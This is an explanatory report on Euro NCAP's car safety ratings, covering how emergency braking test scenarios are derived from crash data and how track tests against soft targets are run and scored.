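# Euro NCAP scenario tests as a precedent for assessing automated driving

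## What Euro NCAP is, and how a rating differs from legal approval

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, is an association in Leuven, Belgium, that tests new cars and publishes a safety rating of zero to five stars for each. It started in 1997 with crash tests, in which a laboratory runs a car into a barrier and uses dummies inside it to estimate how badly people would have been hurt. Since 2014 the stars have also depended on how well a car brakes by itself just before a collision, and since 2020 Euro NCAP has separately graded systems that steer and hold speed while a driver supervises. For these newer tests, engineers stage traffic situations on a track with soft dummy cars and dummy pedestrians, and record how the car responds. Euro NCAP has therefore spent more than a decade independently assessing software that acts on its own in traffic.

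The idea for Euro NCAP came from TRL, a British transport research laboratory, and the UK Department of Transport took it up in 1995, according to Euro NCAP's *Creating a market for safety* (2005). European law then required only one full-scale crash test, in which the car hit a rigid block square on. The test's only aim was to limit how far the steering column moved into the cabin, according to *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016), whose authors all work for Euro NCAP, its members or its laboratories. Nobody published the results of even the legal tests, so buyers could not compare cars, according to FIA Region I's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017).

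Three organisations joined the UK department in November 1996: the Swedish National Road Administration, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA, the international motoring and motor sport federation) and International Testing, a consumer research group. According to FIA Region I, the Dutch government was also among the first backers. The first results, for seven small cars, came out on 4 February 1997, and some manufacturers criticised them. Manufacturers later dropped their objections and began to pay for tests of their own cars.

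Euro NCAP's *How safe is your car* lists the organisation's 16 current members, none of which is a carmaker. Nine are public authorities: ministries in Austria, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK, the road administrations of Norway and Sweden, and the government of Catalonia. The other seven are the FIA, the German and Italian motoring clubs (ADAC and ACI), a consumer research body, two research centres that work for insurers, and DEKRA, a German vehicle inspection company.

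### Who pays, and for which cars

Whoever nominates a car pays for its test. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), the nominator can be a member, the manufacturer, or a third party with an interest in the model. (A protocol here is the published document that specifies how laboratories run and score a test.) Each member sponsors at least one car a year, typically one that is important in its own market, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*. Euro NCAP says a full programme costs several hundred thousand euros and uses at least six cars: four for the crash tests, one for the pedestrian impact tests and one for the track tests.

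Manufacturers can pay for the rating of their own cars, so many of the selection rules guard against specially prepared ones. According to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*, the organisation generally buys cars anonymously from dealers if the model is already on sale. If dealers do not have it yet, staff pick cars at random at the factory or draw vehicle identification numbers from a list the manufacturer supplies. Every car must come from series production and carry the latest software. Euro NCAP tests only one variant, normally the best-seller, and for the basic rating it generally counts only safety equipment that is standard across the whole model range. Features that need a paid subscription earn no credit. If a laboratory finds a prototype part, the manufacturer pays for a retest and cannot use the convenient number-list method for its next two models.

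The choice of laboratory looks like the weaker point, because the sponsor normally chooses it and the laboratory has an obvious interest in getting the sponsor's next order. Euro NCAP limits this by letting a car make have no more than three consecutive tests at the same laboratory. Two members, ADAC and DEKRA, also run laboratories.

Euro NCAP tells consumers that around 90 percent of new cars sold have a valid rating. In November 2025, its secretary general reported a lower figure of 78 percent for cars newly registered in the EU and UK in the third quarter of that year (van Ratingen, 2025, *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment*). Another 16 percent had a rating more than six years old, which Euro NCAP treats as expired.

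### A rating beside a type approval

Type approval is the legal procedure by which an authority certifies that a vehicle type meets mandatory requirements before sale. A Euro NCAP rating is additional to this approval, and Euro NCAP begins testing only after the manufacturer has handed over the type-approval certificate.

No law requires a manufacturer to earn stars, and a car with a poor rating can still be sold, whereas a car without legal approval cannot. Participation is not entirely voluntary, though, because a Euro NCAP member can nominate any model on sale without the manufacturer's consent. If the manufacturer withholds data needed for part of the assessment, Euro NCAP gives no score for that part.

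Legal approval is pass or fail, whereas a rating measures degrees of performance, even in a single test run. In the first braking tests, a car that approached a slower car with a speed difference of 30 km/h and hit it with a difference of 10 km/h earned two thirds of the points for that run, because it had cut the difference by two thirds. Every car in a showroom has met the same legal requirements, but buyers can use points to compare those cars, and manufacturers can compete for higher scores.

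Type approval and Euro NCAP have similar arrangements for who does the testing. For type approval, a national authority relies on a technical service, a testing body that the authority designates and the manufacturer engages. Euro NCAP relies on accredited laboratories. The current list from Euro NCAP (2026) has eleven in Europe and three in China. The Chinese laboratories may run only full-scale crash tests, and only together with an accredited European laboratory. In both systems, the manufacturer may pay for the tests. Its representatives can attend a Euro NCAP test and ask staff to correct the set-up, but they may not change anything that influences the result, and laboratory staff can send them off the site if they persist.

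Euro NCAP ratings and legal approval differ most in how quickly new tests can be introduced. In *EuroNCAP and the role of safe vehicles*, Fredriksson, a vehicle safety adviser at the Swedish Transport Administration, writes that more than 30 countries and the car industry have to agree on a regulation, and that introducing a new crash dummy can take up to 20 years. He says a consumer test typically takes two years. That roughly fits emergency braking, where a Euro NCAP working group began on the protocols in 2011 and the tests counted from 2014. Since 2026 Euro NCAP has revised its requirements every three years, less often than before, to give test developers and manufacturers more time (Euro NCAP, 2023).

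Fredriksson works for a member of Euro NCAP, and his comparison leaves out an advantage of law, which is slower but binds every car, including those whose buyers ignore the ratings. Both systems have covered speed assistance. Euro NCAP began to reward speed limiters in 2009. In 2022 the General Safety Regulation, the EU's list of compulsory safety systems, made intelligent speed assistance mandatory for new vehicle types. This technology tells the driver the speed limit and helps them keep to it. From 2026 Euro NCAP goes further and checks on real roads whether the car identifies the limit correctly, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning body.

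### The basic terms

A scenario is a defined traffic situation with set road users, paths and speeds. In one scenario, a child runs out from behind an obstruction on the near side of the road into the path of a car. The definitions of the braking terms below come from Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026).

Many cars have both autonomous emergency braking (AEB) and forward collision warning (FCW). AEB brakes the car automatically when it detects a likely collision. For example, if traffic ahead stops while the driver is glancing at the navigation screen, AEB can brake before the driver looks up. FCW alerts the driver with sound and light, such as a chime and a red symbol, but leaves the braking to the driver.

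Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds left before impact if both parties keep their present speed and path. When one vehicle follows another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car at 50 km/h covers about 13.9 metres a second, so if a stopped bus is 28 metres ahead, the TTC is two seconds. If the bus is rolling forward at 20 km/h, the closing speed falls to 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres a second, and the TTC rises to about 3.4 seconds.

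For systems that drive continuously, the industry uses a scale from the engineering society SAE International:

- At Level 0 the driver does everything, though the car may warn or step in for a moment. Emergency braking belongs here.
- At Level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. The driver must watch the road throughout.
- At Level 3 the car performs the whole driving task under stated conditions, and a person must take over when it asks.
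- At Level 4 it needs no such person within those conditions, and at Level 5 there are no limiting conditions.

The stated conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, make up the system's operational design domain.

The important distinction for testing is between Levels 2 and 3. In assisted driving (Level 2), a car on a motorway may stay in lane and keep its distance, but the driver must still watch for hazards the system might miss, such as a lorry. In automated driving (Level 3 and above), the person behind the wheel may, for example, read messages in a motorway traffic jam until the car asks them to take over. Drivers easily confuse the two. In its roadmap *Vision 2030*, Euro NCAP (2022) says one purpose of its assisted driving grades is to teach buyers that these systems always need the driver's oversight.

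### What Euro NCAP added, and when

| Year | Addition |
|---|---|
| 1997 | First results: frontal and side crash tests, pedestrian protection |
| 2009 | One overall star rating in place of separate ratings for adults, children and pedestrians; driver-assistance technology counts for the first time |
| 2014 | AEB against the rear of another car |
| 2016 | AEB for pedestrians |
| 2018 | AEB for cyclists |
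| 2020 | AEB at junctions; separate grades for assisted driving, outside the stars |
| 2023 | AEB for motorcyclists; crossing traffic at junctions and head-on crashes |
| 2026 | Four-stage scheme: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection, post-crash safety |

Euro NCAP's *The Ratings Explained* confirms the 2009 date. *Implementation of Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, a 2013 Euro NCAP paper by Schram, Williams and van Ratingen, announced the car and pedestrian dates for braking, and a later Euro NCAP timeline extends to cyclist detection in 2018. The 2022 roadmap gives the dates of the assisted driving grades and the 2023 tests. Euro NCAP (2020) lists "Junction Assist" among the terms of its rating review but gives no starting date. The year for junctions comes from a points table of ANCAP, Euro NCAP's Australasian partner, in Fleet Auto News' *Tests Scores Weightings* (2023).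 It shows no points for junctions before 2020, two in 2020–2022, and four from 2023, when crossing traffic was added. Euro NCAP's pages differ slightly on when braking tests started. One press release gives 2013, probably because testing began before the results counted towards the stars.

Euro NCAP (2025) calls the 2026 scheme its largest revision since 2009. The scheme groups tests by whether they concern ordinary driving, the last seconds before a crash, the impact, or the rescue afterwards.

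### The question for automated driving

The first braking tests used three scenarios, all approaching the rear of another car. The 2026 protocol for frontal collisions names 21 scenarios, each describing a collision that will happen unless somebody or something intervenes. A good result is solid evidence that a production car, picked at random, braked in time for a particular target at a particular speed in good weather. It is much weaker evidence of how the car would brake on a wet evening or for an oddly shaped trailer. Schram and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that their target was half a car long, easy for radar to detect, and usable only from straight behind.

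An earlier example comes from frontal crash tests, where the seating procedure always puts the dummy's knees against the same small areas of the dashboard. Manufacturers knew this and kept those areas free of hard parts. Van Ratingen and colleagues write that people in real crashes can hit their knees on almost any part of the dashboard they can reach, and that the untested parts often hid dangerous structures, many of them around the steering column. Euro NCAP responded by inspecting the whole dashboard and deducting points for hazards anywhere on it. It cannot check every traffic situation the way it can check a whole dashboard, and van Ratingen describes the number of potential test scenarios as growing exponentially.

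Gaps in emergency braking tests are tolerable because the driver should be braking anyway. In *On the Road with Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Euro NCAP warned drivers not to rely too heavily on the technology, which might act too late or too weakly in harder situations. A car that drives itself has no attentive driver as a backup. Much of its safety also depends on what it does when no crash is imminent, such as how fast it passes a row of parked cars or whether it waits for a larger gap in traffic. Euro NCAP already lists automated driving functions for its 2029 rating revision. Applying the same method to them requires working out what a fixed set of scenarios can establish about a system that must act in open traffic.

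## Choosing which crashes to test

Anyone who builds a fixed set of scenarios has to decide which crashes to leave out. For emergency braking tests, researchers based these decisions mainly on crash records. They grouped crashes by how the road users had moved and ranked the groups by how many people were killed or seriously injured. Then they chose speeds and impact points for each group and dropped whatever they could not stage safely and repeatably on a test track. They made choices at every step, so the process was less mechanical than the published percentages make it look.

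### Grouping the crashes

Pedestrian crashes show the method most clearly. In *Typical pedestrian accident scenarios for the testing of autonomous emergency braking systems*, Lenard, Danton and colleagues analysed British crashes for the AEB Test Group, a group of insurers' research centres that wanted to compare braking systems. No consumer programme rated these systems at the time.

Choosing the crashes required two sources of data. Police reports for 2008 covered 13,257 cases in which the front of a car hit a pedestrian, but they recorded the road's speed limit, not the car's speed. Investigators in the On-the-Spot study visited crash scenes in two English regions. They could reconstruct the car's speed and whether the driver had a clear view of the pedestrian one second before impact, but their work yielded only 175 usable cases.

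The researchers sorted both sets with cluster analysis, which starts with every crash in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. For each characteristic, the difference between two crashes ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (the largest difference in the data). If car speeds in the data range from 40 to 90 km/h, crashes at 50 and 80 km/h differ by 0.6 on speed. If one also happened in daylight and the other in darkness, that adds 1, for a total distance of 1.6. The distance between two groups is the average distance over all pairs of crashes with one from each group.

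Lenard and colleagues chose this method because its arithmetic is objective and reproducible, but they still had to choose the inputs and when to stop. They used only characteristics that matter on a test track, so they left out the driver's age and the time of day. They accept that other characteristics could have produced different groups. They aimed for about six groups covering 75 to 80 percent of crashes and settled the final number by hand.

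After they removed incomplete records, 10,574 police-reported cases remained. The six largest groups covered 85 percent of them:

| Group of crashes | Share of crashes | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, pedestrian in clear view, mostly crossing | 39% | 24% |
| Mostly children, a vehicle hides them from the driver | 14% | 4% |
| Darkness, pedestrian crosses from the left | 12% | 23% |
| Darkness, pedestrian crosses from the right | 9% | 19% |
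| Car is turning | 6% | 3% |
| Darkness, pedestrian stands in the road or moves along it | 3% | 14% |
| All 17 smaller groups | 15% | 14% |

### Ranking the groups

The groups rank differently by number of crashes than by number of deaths. Crashes involving hidden pedestrians are the second-largest group, but they account for only about ten of the 240 deaths. The three groups in darkness make up 24 percent of crashes but 56 percent of deaths. Even so, none of the five provisional tests that Lenard and colleagues list specifies darkness.

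AsPeCSS, a European research project on pedestrian tests, gave each crash type a weight according to its share of casualties. It worked mainly from German, British and French national data and found seven types that covered about 80 percent of car-to-pedestrian crashes. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project attributed 30 percent of British and German pedestrian deaths to people crossing from the far side of the road in clear view, 23 percent to people crossing from the near side in clear view, and 19 percent to people walking along the road. (The near side is the side next to the kerb, so it is the left in Britain and the right in most of Europe.)

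For the cyclist tests, the Dutch research organisation TNO set up a consortium called CATS with around 20 industry partners. *Overview of main accident scenarios in car-to-cyclist accidents* (Op den Camp, Ranjbar and colleagues, 2015) compares deaths and serious injuries in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. National databases use different categories, so matching them took some guesswork. One Dutch category, side impacts in crossing traffic, contained 327 deaths but did not show whether the cyclist came from the left or the right, so the researchers assigned half to each.

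They also had to decide how much weight to give each country. They left out Italy, where they had only 40 cases. Weighting the other five equally gives each 20 percent, while weighting them by cyclist deaths per inhabitant gives the Netherlands 38 percent and the UK 10 percent. The same three groups dominated in every country: cyclists crossing from the near side, cyclists crossing from the far side, and cyclists riding along the road in the car's direction. Together, these groups covered 63 to 78 percent of the severe crashes.

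PROSPECT, a later European project, found less agreement between countries. Wisch, Lerner and colleagues compared Germany, Hungary and Sweden in *Car-to-cyclist crashes in Europe and derivation of use cases*. In each country, crossing crashes made up roughly half (42 to 52 percent) of the crashes that killed or seriously injured a cyclist. For deaths alone, the largest group in each country was crashes in which the car and cyclist were travelling along the same road, but its share ranged from 25 to 64 percent, a difference that a single European ranking averages out.

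Wisch and colleagues also divided the crashes more finely. A cyclist crossing from the right can be one of several situations, depending on who has priority, whether the driver means to turn, and whether the cyclist is riding in the permitted direction. They began with 4,272 urban crashes from GIDAS, the German in-depth crash study, and ended with 29 detailed situations for cyclists who died or suffered serious injuries. In the highest-ranked one, a car turns towards the near side and a cyclist comes the wrong way along a cycle lane. In the first step they discarded every crash type that made up less than 1 percent of the cases, and together these types accounted for 18 percent of the crashes.

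All of these figures are also shares only of crashes between a cyclist and a passenger car. Nearly half of the 2,065 cyclists who died on EU roads in 2015 died in a crash with one passenger car, so a set of tests that covers 70 percent of such crashes is relevant to roughly a third of cyclist deaths.

### From a group of crashes to a test

In the oldest and simplest test for cars, a car approaches a stationary car from behind. RCAR, an international association of insurers' research centres, published its version as *Procedure for assessing the performance of Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB) systems* (2014). It cites insurance claims and in-depth crash studies and sets test speeds from 10 to 50 km/h as the typical range for real collisions, but gives no figure for the share of crashes this range covers. Euro NCAP still tests automatic braking against a stationary car at these speeds, and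 adds tests at 60 to 80 km/h that a car can pass by warning the driver of a collision.

Three crash types make up around 95 percent of junction crashes in Germany and a third of all police-reported car-to-car crashes there, according to *The potential of clustering methods to define intersection test scenarios* (Sander and Lubbe, 2018). In the first, both vehicles drive straight on and their paths cross. In the second, a car turns left in front of an oncoming vehicle. In the third, a car turns left in front of a vehicle coming from the side. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol for frontal collisions has scenarios for the first two types but not the third.

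Once designers have a crash type, they need exact values for the test, and practical limits then matter as much as crash records. The CATS consortium filled gaps in its crash data by observing traffic. *Observation study into the influence of view blocking obstruction at an intersection* (Op den Camp, de Hair and colleagues, 2015) examines how a blocked view affects the speeds of cyclists and cars. The consortium then tried the draft tests on a track and in simulation.

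*CATS Deliverable 5.1* (Uittenbogaard, Op den Camp and van Montfort, 2016) describes how the partners revised the impact points in the draft cyclist tests. Test designers give the impact point as a percentage of the car's width, with 0 percent at one edge and 50 percent in the middle. In the draft, the edge of the car hit the near-side cyclist and the middle hit the far-side cyclist, and the two tests turned out to be about equally hard. To make them differ in difficulty, the partners moved the near-side impact to 50 percent, which made that test easier, and the far-side impact to 25 percent, which made that one harder. For a cyclist riding ahead of the car, they moved the point from 20 to 25 percent because the equipment could not keep the dummy precisely enough on its line. The crash data were consistent with both the old and the new values.

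Some tests had to wait until test equipment improved or more cars had the relevant systems. AsPeCSS postponed testing crashes with pedestrians walking along the road, although these accounted for 19 percent of deaths, because its dummy could move only between two fixed bearings and a car could not safely drive over the rig. Lenard and colleagues' group postponed head-on crash tests because few cars had systems that could respond to such crashes.

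Both are in the 2026 protocol, although laboratories do not normally run the head-on tests. Euro NCAP classes these as "corner cases", along with the fastest versions of several other tests, because they exceed what the moving platforms can do or could injure staff and damage equipment. A manufacturer that claims points for them must supply simulations or data from its own track.

### The 2026 scenarios

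The 21 scenarios in the protocol fall into four families. In each scenario's code, the first letter, C, stands for the tested car and the second for the other party: C for car, M for motorcyclist, P for pedestrian, B for bicyclist.

| Family | What happens | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Car closes on a stationary, slower or braking car | CCRs, CCRm, CCRb |
| Same direction | Car closes on a stationary or braking motorcycle | CMRs, CMRb |
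| Same direction | Car comes up behind a pedestrian or cyclist | CPLA, CBLA |
| Head-on | Oncoming car drifts into the tested car's lane, or enters it to overtake | CCFhos, CCFhol |
| Turning | Car turns across the path of an oncoming car or motorcycle | CCFtap, CMFtap |
| Turning | Car turns into a pedestrian's or cyclist's path at a junction | CPTA, CBTA |
| Crossing | Car or motorcycle crosses a junction at right angles | CCCscp, CMCscp |
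| Crossing | Adult walks out from the near side, or runs from the far side | CPNA, CPFA |
| Crossing | Child comes out from behind parked cars on the near side | CPNCO |
| Crossing | Cyclist crosses from the near side or the far side | CBNA, CBFA |
| Crossing | Cyclist comes out from behind parked cars on the near side | CBNAO |

The tests reflect registration figures as well as crash data. Euro NCAP's dummy motorcycle follows a specification from a project called MUSE, and its dimensions match the average of the most commonly registered mid-sized motorcycles in Europe.

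### A child behind parked cars

Crash data account for the child-sized dummy, the near-side approach, the parked vehicles and the urban speeds in the child scenario (CPNCO). In the British police data, about 65 percent of the pedestrians in the group with hidden pedestrians were under 16, 57 percent came from the left, which is the near side in Britain, and 97 percent of the crashes happened on roads with a limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less. In the closest group from the On-the-Spot cases, every pedestrian was running, two thirds were children, and the cars were travelling at 35 km/h on average. Euro NCAP runs the test with the car at 10 to 60 km/h, a range centred on that average.

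AsPeCSS first had a child dummy run out from behind an obstruction one metre from the car's path, as the crash data suggested. In tests with a production car, the dummy came into view about 1.3 seconds before an impact at 75 percent of the car's width, and about 0.7 seconds before one at 25 percent. Even with the longer time, the car slowed by only a few km/h. According to CORDIS, the 25 percent case might remain unsolvable far into the future.

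Since every car did badly, the test could not separate good systems from poor ones. The project concluded that it had combined three difficulties in one scenario by making the dummy small, fast and hidden. It worked with Euro NCAP to slow the child dummy to 5 km/h and spread the difficulties over several scenarios. The 2026 protocol still describes the child as running, although it sets the same 5 km/h for a walking adult and 8 km/h for a running one.

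The impact point came from the mechanics of the situation. AsPeCSS modelled a simple braking system that reacts when the pedestrian enters the car's path, takes half a second to reach full braking, and then slows the car by 9 metres per second every second. Suppose that a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 40 km/h and the child is moving at 5 km/h:

- With the impact point at 75 percent of the width, measured from the near side, the child is in the car's path for almost a second and the car stops with about a metre to spare.
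- At 50 percent, the child is in the path for 0.65 seconds and the car hits at about 23 km/h.
- At 25 percent, there is only a third of a second, and the car hits at about 36 km/h.

The child, the car and both speeds are the same each time, and the two outer impact points are only 90 centimetres apart. The 2026 protocol uses all three points and repeats the test in darkness, although every crash in the hidden-pedestrian group of the police data happened in daylight.

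### Whether typical crashes predict performance

According to Euro NCAP's *AEB Cyclist*, the cyclist tests represent typical situations in which a fatal crash could happen. A scenario that is typical in this sense can still be a poor guide to how often a car would avoid crashes of that kind.

Sander and Lubbe tested this on German junction crashes before Euro NCAP introduced its junction tests. They used three clustering methods to group 784 crashes with straight crossing paths and 453 in which a car turned left in front of an oncoming vehicle. From each group they took the most central real crash as the test scenario. They then simulated the crashes with a generic emergency braking system and checked whether the result in each test scenario matched the results in its group.

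Within the groups, the system avoided some crashes but not others, and the central crash did not predict the more common outcome. Small changes in how a scenario was defined could turn a crash into a near miss, much as changing the impact point can in the child scenario. The number of groups also changed substantially with the characteristics the researchers chose. They concluded that they could not reduce junction crashes to a set of test scenarios and still predict real performance.

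This result comes from one simulated braking system and one kind of crash, and Sander and Lubbe, who both worked for the safety supplier Autoliv, allow that other methods might succeed. Nilsson, Lindman and colleagues (2018) found that clustering did identify relevant properties for test scenarios in which cars run off the road, but that is a more modest aim than predicting how a system will perform. The junction result is also particularly awkward for Euro NCAP, which fails a car for any contact in its junction tests, because Sander and Lubbe likewise counted only whether the car avoided the crash.

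The usual argument against more varied tests is that a test has to be repeatable and affordable. A manufacturer that loses points will want to know that another laboratory would have got the same result, which is harder to guarantee with more variety. AsPeCSS estimated that small, normal deviations in where the dummy meets the car could shift the car's overall result by about 5 percent in either direction in the worst case. Laboratories can reduce that error with repeated runs or more precise equipment, but both cost money. The cost grows quickly with the number of conditions, and the test against a stationary car alone has 56 combinations of speed and impact point.

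This is a good reason to run only a few simple track tests, and such tests are enough for comparing cars under equal conditions. But keeping the tests few and simple does not make their results a better prediction of what happens on the road. Sander and Lubbe proposed simulating many variations and using a limited number of physical tests to check the simulation. AsPeCSS had suggested something similar, in which manufacturers submit their own results for a whole grid of conditions and laboratories confirm them.

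Euro NCAP now has manufacturers predict the outcome for every combination of speed and impact point, and for most scenarios laboratories check a few of these predictions at random. This covers variation within a scenario, but not crash types that have no scenario, such as a left turn in front of a car coming from the side.

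## Running an emergency braking test on a track

The test against a stationary car (CCRs) is the easiest to stage because the target doesn't move, but the July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's protocol for frontal collisions still specifies nearly every detail, including the amount of fuel in the tank and how fast the steering wheel may turn. RCAR gives the reason in its own procedure, which aims for objective, repeatable and reproducible results. A result is repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again, and reproducible if another laboratory also gets it. One example of a CCRs test is a run at 50 km/h with the target straight ahead.

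### Preparing the car

The laboratory starts with a new car, as delivered. Before the test, the manufacturer can ask staff to drive it up to 100 km on town and country roads so that its sensors can calibrate themselves among other traffic and roadside objects.

If nobody has done this drive, staff condition the brakes and tyres on the track. They make 20 moderate stops from 56 km/h and three hard stops from 72 km/h that trigger the anti-lock system, then drive for five minutes to cool the brakes. The tyres must be new and of the type the manufacturer fits. The driver wears off the sheen that the mould leaves on new rubber by driving round a tight circle three times in each direction and then weaving at 56 km/h.

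Next, staff fill the tank to at least 90 percent, top up the other fluids, leave the spare wheel and tools in place and weigh the car. They then add 200 kg, made up of the test driver, the measuring equipment and ballast. The total must be within 1 percent of the intended weight. The balance between the front and rear axles must also stay close to the original, because moving weight forwards or backwards changes how a car brakes.

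Many cars let the driver choose between early and late warnings. The laboratory selects the middle setting or, if there are two middle settings, the later one, so a manufacturer cannot earn points with an extra-cautious setting that most owners would change. The system must also switch on automatically at the start of every journey, and one brief push of a button must not turn it off.

Some cars brake or warn earlier when a camera detects that the driver is distracted. Staff normally switch this function off. If the manufacturer wants to use it in the test, the laboratory either uses a driver the system classes as distracted or covers the sensor so that it cannot detect the driver's state. Finally, staff may make up to ten runs at the lowest speed at which the emergency braking system should work, to check that it is functioning.

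### The soft target

The stationary "car" is a soft target called the Global Vehicle Target. The tested car may hit it, so it has to give way without damaging the car or injuring anyone. It also has to produce the same signals as a real car in every kind of sensor that might be looking for one:

- A camera picks out a car by its shape and visible features. The target needs the right dimensions and markings from every angle, and it must keep its shape while moving.
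- Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echo to measure distance and closing speed. A soft dummy would reflect very little by itself, so its makers have to build in materials that return an echo as strong as a real car's.
- Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light, usually in the near infrared, just beyond what people can see. The target's surfaces have to reflect that light as a car's bodywork would.

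The technical requirements are in the ISO 19206 series, from the International Organization for Standardization. *Road vehicles* (2021), part 3 of the series, covers car targets. It describes a target modelled on small, common cars and adds requirements for far-infrared cameras, which detect heat. Radar seems to be the hardest sensor to design a target for, since the annex on radar properties fills 28 of the document's 51 pages, while the one on visual and near-infrared properties fills five.

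Part 2 covers pedestrians and part 4 covers cyclists. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), which is part 5, covers motorcycles and other powered two-wheelers. In October 2025 ISO added part 7, which gives a method for checking that the moving platform under a target keeps to its intended path and speed.

Human dummies need moving legs as well as the right outline, because swinging limbs produce small, distinctive changes in a radar echo. ANCAP's *AEB / LSS Vulnerable Road User Systems*, the Australasian version of an earlier Euro NCAP protocol, specifies that the dummies wear a black shirt and blue trousers.

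A shared target lets laboratories compare cars fairly and lets manufacturers develop their systems against the object that the laboratory will use. If every laboratory built its own dummy, a car might brake for one but not for another, and it would be unclear whether a low score was due to the car or the dummy. Laboratories may therefore use only equipment on Euro NCAP's list. In June 2026, for example, AB Dynamics' *Soft Pedestrian 360 Child approved by Euro NCAP* (2026) announced that the company's child dummy could now be used in official tests. Just Auto's *Euro NCAP approves AB Dynamics child pedestrian ADAS test target* reports that the developers adjusted the dummy's reflectivity using radar and lidar measurements and encased its leg motors in foam to protect the cars that hit it.

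The drawback of a shared target is that manufacturers know what it looks like and could tune their software to it, just as they once designed dashboards around the knees of crash-test dummies. The more closely the target resembles a real car, the less they gain from doing this.

Hitting a soft target can still cause harm at some speeds. In junction tests with the motorcycle target, the laboratory may therefore program a robot to brake the tested car at the last point where it can still stop short of the motorcycle's path.

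### The run

A test driver sits in the car, but a robot normally turns the steering wheel and another can work the accelerator. The test begins when the TTC is four seconds. At 50 km/h that is 55.6 metres from the target. From then until the car first warns, brakes or intervenes in some other way, the run has to stay within these limits:

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 50 to 51 km/h |
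| Sideways distance of the car from its planned line | Up to 5 cm |
| Sideways distance of the target from its planned position | Up to 10 cm |
| Rate at which the car changes direction | Up to 1 degree per second |
| Speed at which the steering wheel turns | Up to 15 degrees per second |

A run is invalid if it goes outside any of the limits before the car reacts. After that the limits no longer apply, because the laboratory wants to measure the car's reaction.

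The steering limits keep the car straight and prevent steering movements from cancelling the automatic braking. Many systems cancel it when the wheel is turned sharply or the accelerator is pressed firmly, since either suggests that the driver is dealing with the danger. For the same reason, the robot or driver must release the accelerator once the car has slowed by 5 km/h, and nobody may touch the brake or clutch. The run ends when the car stops or touches the target.

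The laboratory finds the impact speed from two outlines in the recorded data instead of judging the moment of contact by eye. One outline follows the front of the car through seven points, whose coordinates the manufacturer supplies and the laboratory checks. The other is a box around the target. The impact speed is the car's speed when the two outlines meet. If the target is moving in the same direction, the laboratory subtracts the target's speed.

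Instruments record position and speed at least 100 times a second, with speed accurate to 0.1 km/h and position to 3 cm. At 100 readings a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 14 cm between readings.

Laboratories also record when braking began. Under the 2026 rules, they find the first moment when the car is slowing at more than 3 m/s², then go back to the point where it passed 1 m/s². Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2023) used thresholds of 1 and 0.3 m/s². Braking in the same run can therefore be recorded as starting slightly later under the 2026 rules, which affects comparisons of reaction times between the two versions.

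### When the car must brake

At constant deceleration, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. A speed of 50 km/h is 13.9 metres per second. If the car brakes at 9 m/s², it needs 13.9² ÷ 18, or 10.7 metres, to stop. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in 0.77 seconds, so it must start braking when the TTC is 0.77 seconds or more.

This is the latest possible moment if the brakes reach full force instantly and hold it, and the car stops with its bumper just touching the target. The track surface must have a friction coefficient of at least 0.9 for a standard reference tyre, which corresponds to a deceleration of about 8.8 m/s², so 9 m/s² is also close to the most that the surface is guaranteed to allow.

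Real brakes take time to reach full force. If the force rises steadily over half a second, as in the AsPeCSS braking model, the car needs 14.1 metres to stop and must start braking at a TTC of about 1.0 seconds. That still leaves a comfortable margin in this test, because the target has been in plain view since before the TTC fell to four seconds.

The tolerances are tight because small errors have large effects near the limit. If a car travelling at 50 km/h begins ideal braking one metre too late, a delay of 0.07 seconds, it hits the target at 15 km/h. If it brakes at the right place but is travelling at 51 km/h, it hits at 10 km/h. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so one that needs only a little more room to stop can still hit the target quite fast.

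Euro NCAP allows a further tolerance of 2 km/h when it compares a measured impact speed with the manufacturer's prediction, because results vary between laboratories, manufacturers' own tests and simulations. If the manufacturer predicted that the car would stop in time, the laboratory accepts an impact below 2 km/h. This tolerance is small, because a car under full braking slows from 2 km/h to a stop in under 2 cm, which is less than the permitted error in measuring its position. To pass reliably, the car therefore has to stop with some room to spare.

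### When a warning must come

In the runs at 60 to 80 km/h, where a warning can be enough, the laboratory uses a robot to press the brake pedal, because drivers react and brake differently. Brake pedals also differ between models, so the laboratory first has to find out how hard the robot should press. Following Euro NCAP's *Brake and accelerator characterization procedure* (2025), it presses the pedal slowly from 80 km/h in at least three runs and fits a curve to the results, which gives the pedal travel and force that decelerate that car at 4 m/s².

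During the test, the accelerator is released one second after the warning starts. The robot begins to press the brake 1.2 seconds after the warning and reaches the chosen pedal position about 0.2 seconds later. Euro NCAP considers this braking typical of a real driver in an emergency. The deceleration is less than half that in the previous example.

At 80 km/h the car covers 22.2 metres per second, so the calculation is as follows:

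- During the 1.2 seconds of reaction time, the car travels 26.7 metres.
- Braking from 80 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 22.2² ÷ 8, or 61.7 metres.
- The total is 88.4 metres, which the car would cover in about 4.0 seconds at its original speed.

The warning must therefore come about 4.0 seconds before impact, almost exactly when the test starts. If it came three seconds before impact, the car would still hit the target at about 47 km/h.

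These figures also ignore the slight slowing after the accelerator is released and the short time the brakes take to build up force. They assume a deceleration of exactly 4 m/s², but the protocol allows up to 4.5 m/s², which would bring the latest warning down to about 3.7 seconds. More importantly, the laboratory sets the pedal force with no obstacle ahead, and the car may add its own braking when there is one.

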